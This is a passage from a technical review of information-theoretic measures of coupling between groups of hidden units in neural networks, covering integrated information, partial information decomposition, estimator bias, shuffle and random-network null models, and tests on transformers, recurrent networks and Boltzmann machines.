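| Causal density | average of I(A;B′) given B, and I(B;A′) given A | 0.106 | 0.015 |

As the shared noise increases, stochastic interaction quadruples, integrated synergy and causal density nearly vanish, and whole-minus-sum Φ becomes negative. Mediano and colleagues found that shared noise does not affect geometric integrated information, Φ_G, in this system. Φ_G is the smallest divergence between the system's statistics and those of any model in which the links between the parts are cut. Decoder-based Φ*, the information lost when a decoder ignores those links, falls to zero as c approaches 1.

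The measures disagree partly because they are zero under different conditions. Stochastic interaction is zero only if each part depends on its own past alone and the noise in the parts is independent, so it counts shared noise as integration. Φ_G can be zero even when the parts share noise. For two parts, causal density and Φ_G are both zero exactly when neither part's current state improves the prediction of the other's next state from the other's own current state. But these two measures still respond differently to shared noise when they aren't zero, so knowing when a measure is zero isn't enough to predict its other values.

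Whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative because it subtracts each part's information separately, so information that both parts carry is subtracted twice. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading it as net synergy, in which case a negative value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, not that the parts are uncoupled.

In an eight-node network optimised for high Φ, by contrast, shared noise slightly increased both Φ_G and integrated synergy, and whole-minus-sum Φ no longer became negative. Mediano and colleagues also ranked six eight-node networks by each measure. The fully connected network came last on all six measures, and a simple one-way ring came first on most. The ranking by a conventional index of network complexity was very different, with the one-way ring last. Mediano and colleagues concluded that integrated synergy, Φ* and causal density best captured the combination of integration and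 separate activity they were looking for, and called whole-minus-sum Φ erratic.

These results come from linear systems with Gaussian noise, so they don't establish which measure would work best on a trained network. They do show that "integrated information" refers to more than one quantity. A study should state which formula it used and check that another one gives the same ordering.

It would also be wrong to call any of these numbers an approximation to Tononi's Φ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Integrated information theory* that an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. Φ has neither for real physical systems. Its formula requires that a system's next state depend only on its present one at every scale of description, and brains do not meet this requirement. Barrett and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 2018 comparison,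 call the existing measures proxies and note that they often move in opposite directions when a parameter changes.

### Synergy and redundancy

Integrated synergy relies on partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. PID divides the information that several sources carry about a target into separate amounts, called atoms. The sources could be two groups of hidden units, A and B, and the target Y could be the network's output. There are then four atoms: redundancy (Red), which either group provides; the unique information of A and of B (Unq); and synergy (Syn), which only both groups together provide. They satisfy three equations:

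I(A;Y) = Red + Unq(A)

I(B;Y) = Red + Unq(B)

I(A,B;Y) = Red + Unq(A) + Unq(B) + Syn

If A and B are copies of a fair coin and Y is the same coin, all 0.693 nats of information they carry about Y are redundant. If A and B are independent fair coins and Y is their XOR, all 0.693 nats are synergistic, even though the mutual information between A and B is zero. Synergy therefore measures how two groups jointly relate to a target, not the coupling between them, and it can change if we choose another target for the same hidden units.

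Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so we need an additional definition, usually of redundancy. A common choice is minimum mutual information, which sets Red to the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). Redundancy is then zero exactly when at least one source carries no information about the target Y. Synergy is I(A,B;Y) minus the larger of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y), so it is zero exactly when one source alone provides all the information about Y that the two provide together.

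The problem grows quickly with the number of sources. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives general formulas for the number of atoms and equations. There are 18 atoms and 7 equations with three sources, and 7,579 atoms and 31 equations with five.

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) extends PID to time. The sources are the current states of two units, and the targets are their next states. Each of the four kinds of information in the present can become any of the four kinds in the future, which makes 16 atoms. One atom is the information that is synergistic now and remains synergistic at the next step. Its size again depends on the definition of redundancy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applies ΦID to pairs of attention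 heads in language models.

### The dispute over redundancy

Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each outcome of the target, the smallest amount of information that any source provides about it, and averaging over the outcomes. Critics soon found an example in which this seems wrong. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let the target be Y = (A, B). Each source provides 0.693 nats about Y, so the definition gives 0.693 nats of redundancy and, by the equations above, 0.693 nats of synergy. But A provides information only about the first coin and B only about the second, so it seems more natural to say that each has 0.693 nats of unique information and that redundancy and synergy are both zero.

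Many researchers therefore require that independent sources have no redundancy about a target that copies them. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) describe an argument against this requirement in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. We could relabel the four outcomes of Y as A, B, C and D, and then nothing about Y would show that it consists of two coins. Information measures normally ignore labels, and if labels don't matter, the intuition about separate coins has no basis in the statistics.

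A system of three units shows the conflict. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, let X₃ be their XOR, and let the target record all three. Any two units are independent and together determine the target, so by the requirement above, they have no redundancy. However, any single unit is redundant with the other two together, because those two determine it. This gives three separate atoms of 0.693 nats, or 2.079 in total. But the target contains only 1.386 nats, so at least one other atom must be negative. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no non-negative decomposition can satisfy both Williams and Beer's axioms and the stricter form of the requirement, in which redundancy about a copy always equals the mutual information between the sources. Matthias and colleagues showed that the weaker form for independent sources is enough to prove this, and that the proof also relies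 on ignoring labels. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) instead uses a three-source conflict to argue for relaxing the rule that the atoms add up to the total.

Matthias and colleagues also proved that, even without this requirement, a PID cannot simultaneously have only non-negative atoms, ignore labels and satisfy a chain rule for redundancy. Ordinary mutual information satisfies a chain rule, which means the information about two targets is the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known.

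To see why, let the targets T₁ and T₂ be independent fair coins, let source A be a copy of T₂, and let source B be the XOR of T₁ and T₂. If we start with T₁, source A provides no information about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once T₁ is known, each source determines T₂, which adds 0.693 nats of redundancy. If we start with T₂, source B provides no information about it, so the redundancy is again zero. Once T₂ is known, source A provides no information about T₁, so the total remains zero. The total should be the same in either order, but it is 0.693 nats when we start with T₁ and zero when we start with T₂.

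Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed measures and find no consensus on which is best. The choice of measure can change the qualitative result. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports that, in one example, four measures count all of each source's information as redundant, two give zero redundancy, and one gives negative redundancy.

Those who use PID reply that it can still be informative without a unique definition. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept that no definition is best for every purpose. They recommend choosing one that suits the data and the subject, and checking whether the results hold under others. They add that many definitions agree in practice. Liardi and colleagues confirm that several give the same decomposition for two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target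 variable. But this agreement is not guaranteed for ΦID, where the target is the next state of two units. Other PID users accept negative atoms as misinformation about the target, or allow labels to matter.

There is a way to limit the damage from the dispute when there are two sources. The three equations imply

Syn = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y) + Red

If all atoms are non-negative, redundancy cannot exceed the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). Synergy is therefore at most I(A,B;Y) minus the larger of those two, and at least I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y), or zero if that is negative. For XOR, both limits are 0.693 nats, so every non-negative definition agrees. For the target that copies two coins, the limits are 0 and 0.693 nats, so whether there is any synergy depends on the definition. Minimum mutual information always gives the upper limit, so a study that uses only this definition should report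 the lower limit as well.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure | Zero exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain is group A on its own? | Reduced-state entropy | A is in a pure state |
| Do A and B share information? | Mutual information | the joint state is factorised |
| Are A and B entangled, if their joint state is pure? | Reduced-state entropy | the joint state is factorised |
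| Are A and B entangled, if their joint state is mixed? | Negativity | the partial transpose has no negative eigenvalue, which includes all separable and some entangled states |
| Is there any dependence among several units? | Total correlation | all units are independent |
| Does redundancy or synergy dominate among three or more units? | O-information | the two balance, or both are absent |
| How well does the system's current state predict its next one? | Time-delayed mutual information | the two states are independent |
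| Does the whole predict itself better than its parts do, after subtracting redundancy? | Whole-minus-sum Φ | the whole's information about its next state equals the sum of the parts' |
| Do the parts evolve separately, without even shared noise? | Stochastic interaction | each part depends on its own past alone and the noise is independent |
| Does one part help to predict another's next state? | Causal density; Φ_G | for two parts, neither improves the prediction of the other |
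| Does a decoder lose information by ignoring the links between parts? | Φ* | it loses none |
| Does the whole predict its next state better than its best part does? | Integrated synergy ψ (minimum mutual information) | one part alone predicts it equally well |
| Do A and B carry the same information about a target? | PID redundancy (minimum mutual information) | A or B carries none |
| Do A and B together carry information about a target that neither has alone? | PID synergy (minimum mutual information) | one of them carries all that both do |
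| Does jointly held information persist over time? | ΦID synergy | none persists, under the chosen definition of redundancy |

Mutual information is the right starting point for most claims that two groups of hidden units are coupled. Anyone who reports a reduced-state entropy S(A) for a mixed state should also report S(B) and S(AB), so that readers can calculate the mutual information themselves. These two entropies take little extra computation once the joint density matrix is available.

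## Estimating the value and comparing it with null models

To calculate mutual information, we need the probability of every joint state of A and B. In a small Boltzmann machine, we can compute these probabilities exactly. For most networks we have only a sample of states. The simplest method is then the plug-in estimate, which puts the observed frequency of each joint state into the formula as if it were the true probability. The estimate is usually above zero even if A and B are independent.

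Mutual information estimated from few samples tends to be too high. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently, twice each, so the true value is zero. One time in four, both coins change between the first toss and the second. They then either agree on both tosses or disagree on both, and the estimate is 0.693 nats. In all other cases it is zero, so the average estimate is 0.173 nats. The estimate is never negative, so no low values cancel the high ones.

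### The size of the bias

A small sample misses some states and makes others look more common than they are, so the plug-in entropy is too low. With K possible states and N independent samples, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/2N nats. It is largest for the joint entropy, because A and B together have K_A × K_B states, and mutual information subtracts the joint entropy. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the net effect, an upward bias of

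(K_A K_B − 1)/2N − (K_A − 1)/2N − (K_B − 1)/2N = (K_A − 1)(K_B − 1)/2N

Four binary units have 16 joint states, so with four units in each group and 3,000 samples, the bias is 15 × 15 / 6,000 = 0.0375 nats. If the groups are independent, the estimate's standard deviation across samples of this size is only about 0.0035 nats, so repeating the measurement would not reveal the bias. Ten repetitions would all give values near 0.0375, and the result would be highly significant in a test against zero.

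The bias also depends on the length of each agent's record. An agent that keeps itself running for 3,000 steps produces ten times as many samples as one that stops after 300, so its bias is about a tenth as large. The short-lived agent would appear more tightly coupled even if neither agent had any coupling. Cutting all records to the same length makes the comparison fair, but each value is still too high.

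### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction subtracts the bias given by the formula from the estimate. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) requires that every joint state occur in the data. With eight binary units in each group, there are 65,536 joint states, so 3,000 samples miss most of them. The formula would give a bias of 10.8 nats, although the mutual information of two such groups cannot exceed 5.545 nats.

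Another method, quadratic extrapolation, uses the way the bias changes with N. The researcher repeats the estimate on halves and quarters of the data and fits a curve with terms in 1/N and 1/N². The corrected value is the point that the curve reaches for an infinite sample:

I = [8 I(N) − 6 I(N/2) + I(N/4)] / 3

For example, if the three estimates are 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.15 nats, the corrected value is zero.

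Shuffling is another way to estimate the bias. Randomly re-pairing the states of A with those of B destroys any link between them but leaves the frequencies within each group unchanged, so any information still measured is bias. Shuffle subtraction removes that amount from the original estimate. This tends to remove too much, because shuffled data spread over more joint states than coupled data and so have a larger bias. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, which deals with brain recordings, found that subtracting a value computed from randomised data severely underestimated the information. Better corrections made the estimate accurate with about three trials per possible response, whereas the plug-in method needed about 100.

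Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, tested ways to correct sampling bias in estimates of synergy and redundancy. For discrete data, shuffle subtraction left small errors, mostly underestimates of synergy, while extrapolation mostly overestimated it. A weighted combination of the two worked best.

Synergy needs the correction most. If the target has S possible values and each source has R, the bias of synergy grows as S × R²/N, while that of redundancy grows no faster than S × R/N. In three sets of recordings from animal brains, Lorenz and colleagues found that uncorrected synergy exceeded the corrected value by about 60, 200 and 800 per cent. In two of the three sets, synergy wrongly appeared larger than redundancy before correction. They also used human brain recordings from just before a visual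 stimulus appeared, when brain activity could not contain information about it. The plug-in estimates of information and synergy were still above zero, and the corrections removed both.

For discrete data, Lorenz and colleagues recommend more than 4 × S × R² samples, where S is the number of target states and R is the number of states each group can take. By this rule, two groups of four binary hidden units and a binary target would need more than 2,048 samples. With eight units in each group, they would need more than 524,288.

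### Shuffles and slow changes

Shuffling also provides a significance test. The researcher makes M shuffled copies of the data, repeats the estimate on each, and counts how many reach the observed value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of null values at or above the observed one) / (M + 1)

The smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 shuffled copies and 0.0099 with 100. If the samples are independent and there is no coupling, the real and shuffled estimates have a similar bias, so the bias alone does not produce a small p.

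However, this test is unreliable when successive states of a network or agent are alike, as they often are. Suppose we record 3,000 steps but the states of both groups change only every tenth step. We then have only 300 independent samples, and the formula gives a bias of 0.375 nats. (If all 256 joint states are equally likely, the exact bias is about 0.44 nats, because the formula is less accurate with only about one sample per state.) An ordinary shuffle moves steps individually, which breaks up the runs of ten. The shuffled estimates therefore average about 0.0375 nats, as they would for 3,000 independent samples, and the test easily mistakes two independent groups for coupled ones.

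A block shuffle avoids this by moving each run of consecutive steps as a unit. In the example, moving whole runs of ten preserves the repeats and raises the shuffled estimates to about 0.44 nats, which matches the original estimate. If the changes don't come at regular intervals, each block should be several times longer than a hidden unit's state usually lasts.

For an agent that acts in separate episodes, one can instead pair A's record from one episode with B's record from another, step by step. This pairing also preserves coupling that arises because both groups change over the episode, for example because each encodes the time remaining.

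### Continuous activations

If activations are continuous, the mutual information itself may be infinite. Suppose a unit in A is an exact copy of a unit in B, and its activation is uniformly distributed over some range. If we divide the range into k equal bins, the mutual information between the binned activations is ln k, which is 2.303 nats with 10 bins and 4.605 with 100. It grows without limit as the bins shrink. In a deterministic network, this happens whenever both groups exactly preserve the same continuous quantity from the input.

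Adding noise makes the value finite, but the amount of noise then determines the value. If the copied activation is Gaussian with variance 1 and we add independent noise of variance 0.01 to each copy, the mutual information is 1.96 nats. With noise of variance 0.0001, it is 4.26 nats.

Researchers had this difficulty when measuring how much information each layer of a network holds about the correct answer. According to *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), Saxe and colleagues (2018) and Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) showed that this quantity is ill-defined for deterministic networks with continuous inputs, and that the choice of bins or noise dominates the estimates. Later researchers looked for better-behaved quantities, such as sliced mutual information, which averages mutual information over random one-dimensional projections of the activations but adds a choice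 of projections.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses the pattern of which ReLU units are on or off for each input. This pattern is already discrete, so its mutual information with the correct label is finite, and there is no need to choose a bin width. But a large network has so many possible patterns that nearly every sample may get its own, and then the pattern appears to determine the label perfectly, whatever the network has learned.

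To detect this, the paper reports occupancy, the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of samples. Bias corrections did not help when occupancy was above 0.9. The correction based on the first-order formula subtracted 3.75 nats on average, which made estimates negative. Three others left estimates within 0.05 nats of the maximum. The same problem would affect estimates of mutual information between two groups of units, which approach ln N (8.0 nats for 3,000 samples) if every sample puts each group in a new state.

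Another control in the paper was to train networks on randomly permuted labels. One network with three layers of 25 units classified only 15.9 per cent of points correctly, close to the 14.3 per cent expected from guessing among seven classes. Its patterns still had 1.69 nats of information about the true labels, out of a possible 1.83, because points of the same class lay close together and dividing the space finely was enough to separate the classes. In a network with layers of five units, permuting the labels lowered the information from 1.35 to 0.98 nats.

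Agreement between estimators does not rule out these errors. Across 75 networks, the pattern-based estimates correlated at about 0.9 with those from three established methods, but according to the paper, finite-sample estimators can share a bias.

### Shared inputs and activity levels

The coupling between two hidden units may come entirely from a shared input, even when the estimate is accurate, as with the 0.222 nats in the earlier RBM example. An ordinary shuffle also removes the dependence caused by the input, so the test still counts the pair as coupled. Shuffling only among samples with the same input preserves that dependence. The null value is then also 0.222 nats, which shows that the input explains all of the coupling.

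Shuffling among samples with the same input changes nothing in a deterministic network, because the same input always produces the same activations. The researcher can instead hold one feature of the input fixed, such as an agent's distance from danger, and shuffle among situations that share it. This shows how much of the coupling the feature explains. Estimating mutual information within each situation and averaging the results gives a bias that grows in proportion to the number of situations. With ten situations, 3,000 samples and four binary units on each side, the bias is again about 0.375 nats.

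Mutual information also depends on how often the units are active. The two hidden units in the example have the same statistics as two units that are each active half the time and joined by a direct connection of weight 3.03. Adding a bias of 2 to each unit makes them active about 96 per cent of the time and reduces their mutual information from 0.222 to 0.028 nats, although the connection is unchanged. Saturation similarly lowers the measured information between continuous units, because most activations then lie near one end of the range and fall into the same bin.

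A common remedy is to divide mutual information by the entropy of one group, but in this example that only narrows the difference. The ratio is 0.32 before adding the bias and 0.15 after. For two binary units, one can compare the log odds ratio, ln(p₁₁p₀₀/p₁₀p₀₁), which equals the connection weight in both cases. For larger groups, it is safer to compare networks with similar activity levels, or each network with null models that match its activity levels.

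*Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) introduces NuMIT, which normalises synergy and redundancy values using null models, and reports that it improves on dividing by entropy.

### Random quantum states

A quantum state with no designed or learned structure can have very high reduced-state entropy. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, considered a pure state drawn at random from all the pure states of A and B together. If A has m levels and B has n, with m no larger than n, the average entropy of A is

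S = Σ 1/k − (m − 1)/2n, with k running from n + 1 to mn

According to *Average Entropy of a Subsystem from its Average Tsallis Entropy*, Page checked this formula for m up to 5 and conjectured that it holds in general, which others later proved. If eight two-level units are split into two halves of four, then m = n = 16 and the average entropy is about 2.27 nats, or 82 per cent of the 2.77 maximum.

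With one unit on each side, the average is 0.333 nats, or 48 per cent of the maximum. With eight units on each side, it is 5.05 nats, or 91 per cent. Dividing by the maximum therefore does not make systems of different sizes comparable.

Page's formula applies only to pure states. The thermal state of a quantum Boltzmann machine is mixed, so a suitable null model is a machine with the same layout and temperature but with random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones.

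Strong entanglement can prevent a network from learning. In *Entanglement Induced Barren Plateaus*, Ortiz Marrero, Kieferová and Wiebe (2021) studied entanglement between the visible and hidden units, not between two groups of hidden units. In a typical random quantum network with many more hidden than visible units, the visible units are almost maximally mixed, so measuring them gives results close to random guessing. The results can differ from guessing by at most an amount proportional to √(D_v/D_h), where D_v and D_h are the numbers of levels of the visible and hidden parts. Adding two hidden units halves this bound.

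Changing a parameter then has almost no effect on the output, so training has little to guide it, a problem physicists call a barren plateau. Ortiz Marrero and colleagues found that networks can often avoid this problem if their entanglement grows only with the size of the boundary between visible and hidden units.

The result for quantum Boltzmann machines needs stronger assumptions, including that the Hamiltonian's eigenvectors are effectively random. A machine with few connections or a carefully designed structure may not satisfy these assumptions. The result still undermines the idea that more entanglement means more learned structure.

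### Randomly initialised networks

A shuffle test checks whether two groups of hidden units depend on each other. It cannot show that training caused the dependence, because units with random weights also share inputs and become coupled. To test for an effect of training, we must apply the same measurement to networks with the same architecture and random weights. Other interpretability methods have given plausible results on such networks.

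*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probes, which are simple models that try to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes predicted sentiment better than chance from every layer of BERT, an early language model. But no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for parts of speech did better than the random copies only in the middle layers.

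Another experiment used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies of the model kept its learned word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45, and probes after the random layers still reached about 0.38. The trained model's final layers outperformed the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. Training the layers therefore improved the predictions, but comparing the probes only with chance would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

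Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They used trained and random Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in larger ones. When they replaced the word embeddings with fresh noise for every word, scores fell to near chance, so the scoring could detect some failures.

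Heap and colleagues distinguished the trained networks from the random ones with a different statistic, which measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens (words or word fragments). In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, while features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. This suggests that the high scores partly reflected simple features already present in the text.

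The kind of random network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that a network with random weights resembled the trained network more closely when those weights matched the mean and variance of the trained weights than when they were the network's own starting weights. If a coupling study uses only starting weights for comparison, a change in the size of the weights may look like learned structure. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the place-name experiment, shows what the later layers add.

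### Choices made after seeing the data

The dead salmon in the paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

Searching for a partition creates the same problem. Eight hidden units can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. If there is no coupling and we test each split at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 83 per cent if the tests were independent. The splits overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. One solution is to repeat the whole search on every shuffled copy of the data and compare the best split of the real data with the best split of each copy.

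A threshold chosen to separate two kinds of agent should be tested on agents that weren't used to choose it. Otherwise, its accuracy will tend to be overestimated. Suppose there are ten agents of each kind and their scores are pure noise. The threshold that best separates them will still classify about 62 per cent of them correctly on average, even if we decide in advance which kind should score higher.

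Averaging can also make a weak relationship look strong. If coupling has a correlation of 0.3 with some property across individual agents, averaging 25 agents at each level of that property cancels most of the variation between individuals and raises the correlation to about 0.84. Altman reports a correlation of group means for UCIP. Such a correlation may be accurate for the averages, but it does not show how well the measure works for a single agent.

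A correlation between group averages is also weak evidence when there are few groups. With two groups, it is always 1 or −1 unless the groups have the same average on one of the variables. With three groups and two unrelated Gaussian variables, it is above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29 per cent of the time, however many agents are in each group. A study should therefore report the number of groups and the correlation across individual agents.

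### Confounds and controls

| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | The estimate falls as the sample grows | Correct the bias; use records of equal length |
| Slowly changing states | The value beats an ordinary shuffle but not a block shuffle | Shuffle long blocks, or pair different episodes |
| Continuous deterministic activations | The value grows with more bins or less noise | Fix the bins or noise in advance and report other settings |
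| Nearly every sample has its own state | The value is near its maximum even with permuted labels | Report occupancy; use fewer units or more samples |
| Shared inputs | Coupling vanishes when the input is fixed | Shuffle among samples with the same input or input feature |
| Saturation or different activity levels | Coupling changes with the biases although the connections do not | Match activity levels; report and remove constant units |
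| High coupling without learned structure | Random states or networks score as high as the trained one | Compare with random networks of the same architecture and weight size |
| Partition chosen after seeing the data | The best split loses its advantage on new data | Repeat the search on shuffled data, or test the split on new data |
| Threshold chosen after seeing the data | Accuracy drops on new agents | Fix the threshold before testing it on new agents |
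| Correlation of group means | The correlation is much weaker across individuals | Report individual results and the number of groups |

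## Testing the measure on networks and data whose structure is known

Null models show what a measure gives when there is no structure. A measure can pass every shuffle test and still miss structure that is present, so it also needs testing on systems whose structure the experimenter built in. Researchers have run such tests on transformers, recurrent networks, Boltzmann machines and datasets, using several statistics.

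### Five hidden processes in a transformer

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by five random processes running side by side. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state and emits one of three or four symbols at every step. The transformer receives only one integer for the combination of all five symbols. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and nothing in the numbering shows that a token has parts.

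To predict well, the network has to track what the past tokens imply about the hidden states. A joint representation holds a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states across the five processes, which takes 242 dimensions because the probabilities sum to one. A factored representation describes each process separately with two free numbers, so it needs only 10 dimensions.

The factored representation loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens. If the joint state is a product of five states, one per process, and the next token's effect is a product of five operations, one per process, then the updated joint state is also a product. The network can therefore update the five states in parallel without tracking the joint state.

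Shai and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and counted the directions that account for 95 per cent of the variance. The joint representation would need 135 directions and the factored one 10. An untrained network needed about 100, and the trained network needed 11. This count does not change if we rotate the axes, so it avoids the basis problem described earlier. The main network's shared vector had only 120 coordinates, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 coordinates also tended to use the factored one.

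Shai and colleagues tested whether each process has its own subspace, which a low count alone does not show. They varied the symbols of one process while fixing those of the other four, and found the directions in which the activations changed. The directions for the five processes added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12, so the processes overlapped little. Before training, the sum was far larger than the number needed for all the data together. The overlap between pairs of processes was also well below that in randomly initialised networks, but only for the two main directions of each process.

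The token embeddings had about 12 important directions, as expected if the network had learned the alphabets. An alphabet of three symbols needs two directions and an alphabet of four needs three, so three alphabets of three symbols and two of four need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 directions.

Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, gave less clear results. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 directions, but one with 64 units needed about 16. A network with 256 units had enough for the joint representation, but its representation was still closer to the factored one. Shai and colleagues leave open why the architectures differ.

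### When the processes are not independent

In another experiment, the processes formed a chain where the symbols of earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. The transformer again used 10 dimensions. Although the chain made the processes dependent on each other, they were still independent given the tokens, which is all the factored representation requires.

The chain shows that separate subspaces need not be statistically independent. Each process influences the next, so the network's beliefs about them vary together from sequence to sequence. This should make the mutual information between their subspaces positive, even though the subspaces are nearly at right angles. For independent processes, the mutual information at any given position in the sequence should be close to zero. A researcher who used mutual information alone might conclude that the network had mixed the processes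 in the chain, even though it represented them in separate subspaces.

Shai and colleagues then broke the independence condition by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. To see why this couples beliefs about the processes, suppose a token reports two fair bits correctly with probability 0.8 and is otherwise drawn at random from the four combinations. After the token "1, 1", the probability of two ones is 0.85, and each other combination has probability 0.05. Each bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.9. But if we learn that the first bit is 0, the token must have been random, so the probability that the second is 1 drops to 0.5. The mutual information between the bits is now 0.063 nats, up from zero before the token arrived. Noise that affected each bit separately would have left them independent.

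At every noise level ε from 0 to 0.5, the transformer's representation collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near 10 dimensions when ε was at most 0.05. With more noise, it later expanded into more dimensions, and the transformer's predictions improved. Shai and colleagues interpret the early collapse as a built-in preference for factored representations, even when such representations make predictions worse.

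A simpler explanation is that the network learns the most useful information first. In the two-bit example, the token provides 0.799 nats of information about the bits, and separate beliefs retain 0.736 nats, or 92 per cent. At ε = 0.5 they retain 84 per cent. Separate beliefs are therefore a good first approximation at both noise levels. A network that reduced its largest errors first would also form them along the way, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the order of learning than for the reason behind it.

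### Beliefs that become mixed over time

*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies a task in which separate beliefs about each hidden variable are not enough. Each episode has one or more hidden variables, each with one of ten possible values. Over 30 steps, a recurrent network sees five binary signals whose probabilities depend on all the variables together. The network also receives the parameters that describe how the variables interact, and it must infer the value of one variable, the goal.

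Schwarcz compares the network with two ideal observers. Joint Bayes tracks the probability of every combination of values. Naive Bayes keeps a separate belief about each variable and treats each new signal as if the earlier ones had revealed nothing about the other variables. Factorization Regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two observers' beliefs about the goal, which measures how far apart those beliefs are.

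For a small example, let the goal G and another variable K be fair bits. If G = 0, each signal is a fair coin toss. If G = 1, each signal is 1 with probability 0.9 when K = 1 and 0.1 when K = 0. Averaged over K, the signal is 1 half the time whatever the value of G, so naive Bayes never updates its belief about G. Joint Bayes does not update its belief about G after one signal either, but its posterior now has 0.102 nats of mutual information between G and K. It then raises the probability that G = 1 to 0.62 if the next signal matches the first, and lowers it to 0.26 if the next signal differs. Factorization Regret is zero after one signal and 0.030 nats after two matching ones.

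Schwarcz trained one recurrent network fully and another as an echo state network, in which the recurrent weights stay at their random starting values and only the input and output layers are trained. With one hidden variable, they performed equally well. With two, the fully trained network matched joint Bayes, while the echo state network levelled off at the accuracy of naive Bayes. These results are averages over five training runs. The gap remained when the two networks had the same number of trainable parameters. Schwarcz found the same pattern with three variables, but ran that experiment only once.

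PCA of the beliefs showed that after one observation, the values of the two variables lay along separate directions for both networks and both observers. After 30 observations, they were still separate for the fully trained network and joint Bayes, but had become mixed for the echo state network and naive Bayes. In this experiment, mixing happened only in the systems that failed to use the interactions between variables, so it is not a general property of recurrent networks.

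The mixing that Schwarcz calls entanglement is almost the opposite of coupling as defined here. Naive Bayes treats the variables as independent at every step, so its joint belief factorises and has zero mutual information, yet its PCA plot looks mixed, whereas joint Bayes has a coupled belief and its plot looks separate. The analysis also used the networks' output beliefs, not their hidden units, so it does not show whether groups of hidden units became coupled.

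Schwarcz examined the networks' internal activity at moments when the best update depended strongly on earlier observations. At these moments, activity in the fully trained network expanded across many low-variance directions, whereas activity in the echo state network shrank. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that counting only the dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance could miss the directions in which a network handles interactions.

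### Recovering couplings with a Boltzmann machine

The Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, provides data with exactly known couplings. It is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbours tend to agree. The temperature sets how strongly neighbours are coupled, and in the basic version no other pairs are coupled. Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, trained RBMs on samples from one- and two-dimensional Ising models at various temperatures. They derived a formula that uses the trained weights to calculate the couplings between pairs and larger groups of visible units.

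We can derive the pair coupling by summing over the hidden units. For units with values 0 and 1, the coupling between visible units 1 and 2, with the other visible units at 0, is

J₁₂ = Σⱼ ln [(1 + e^(bⱼ + W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ))(1 + e^(bⱼ)) / ((1 + e^(bⱼ + W₁ⱼ))(1 + e^(bⱼ + W₂ⱼ)))]

where bⱼ is the bias of hidden unit j and W₁ⱼ and W₂ⱼ are its weights. This is the log odds ratio from the previous section. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (2020) obtains an RBM's couplings of every order from a general estimator of this kind, and shows that the estimator also returns the pair couplings of the Ising model.

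The formula is exact for the trained machine, but the machine may not have learned the data exactly. *The Accuracy of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Models of Ising Systems* (Yevick and Melko, 2020) trained RBMs on 600,000 samples of an 8 × 8 grid to study how the learning rate, the number of hidden units and the threshold function affect the results. *Thermodynamics of the Ising model encoded in restricted Boltzmann machines* (2022) trained machines on much larger grids and used them to estimate physical quantities such as entropy and the temperature of the phase transition.

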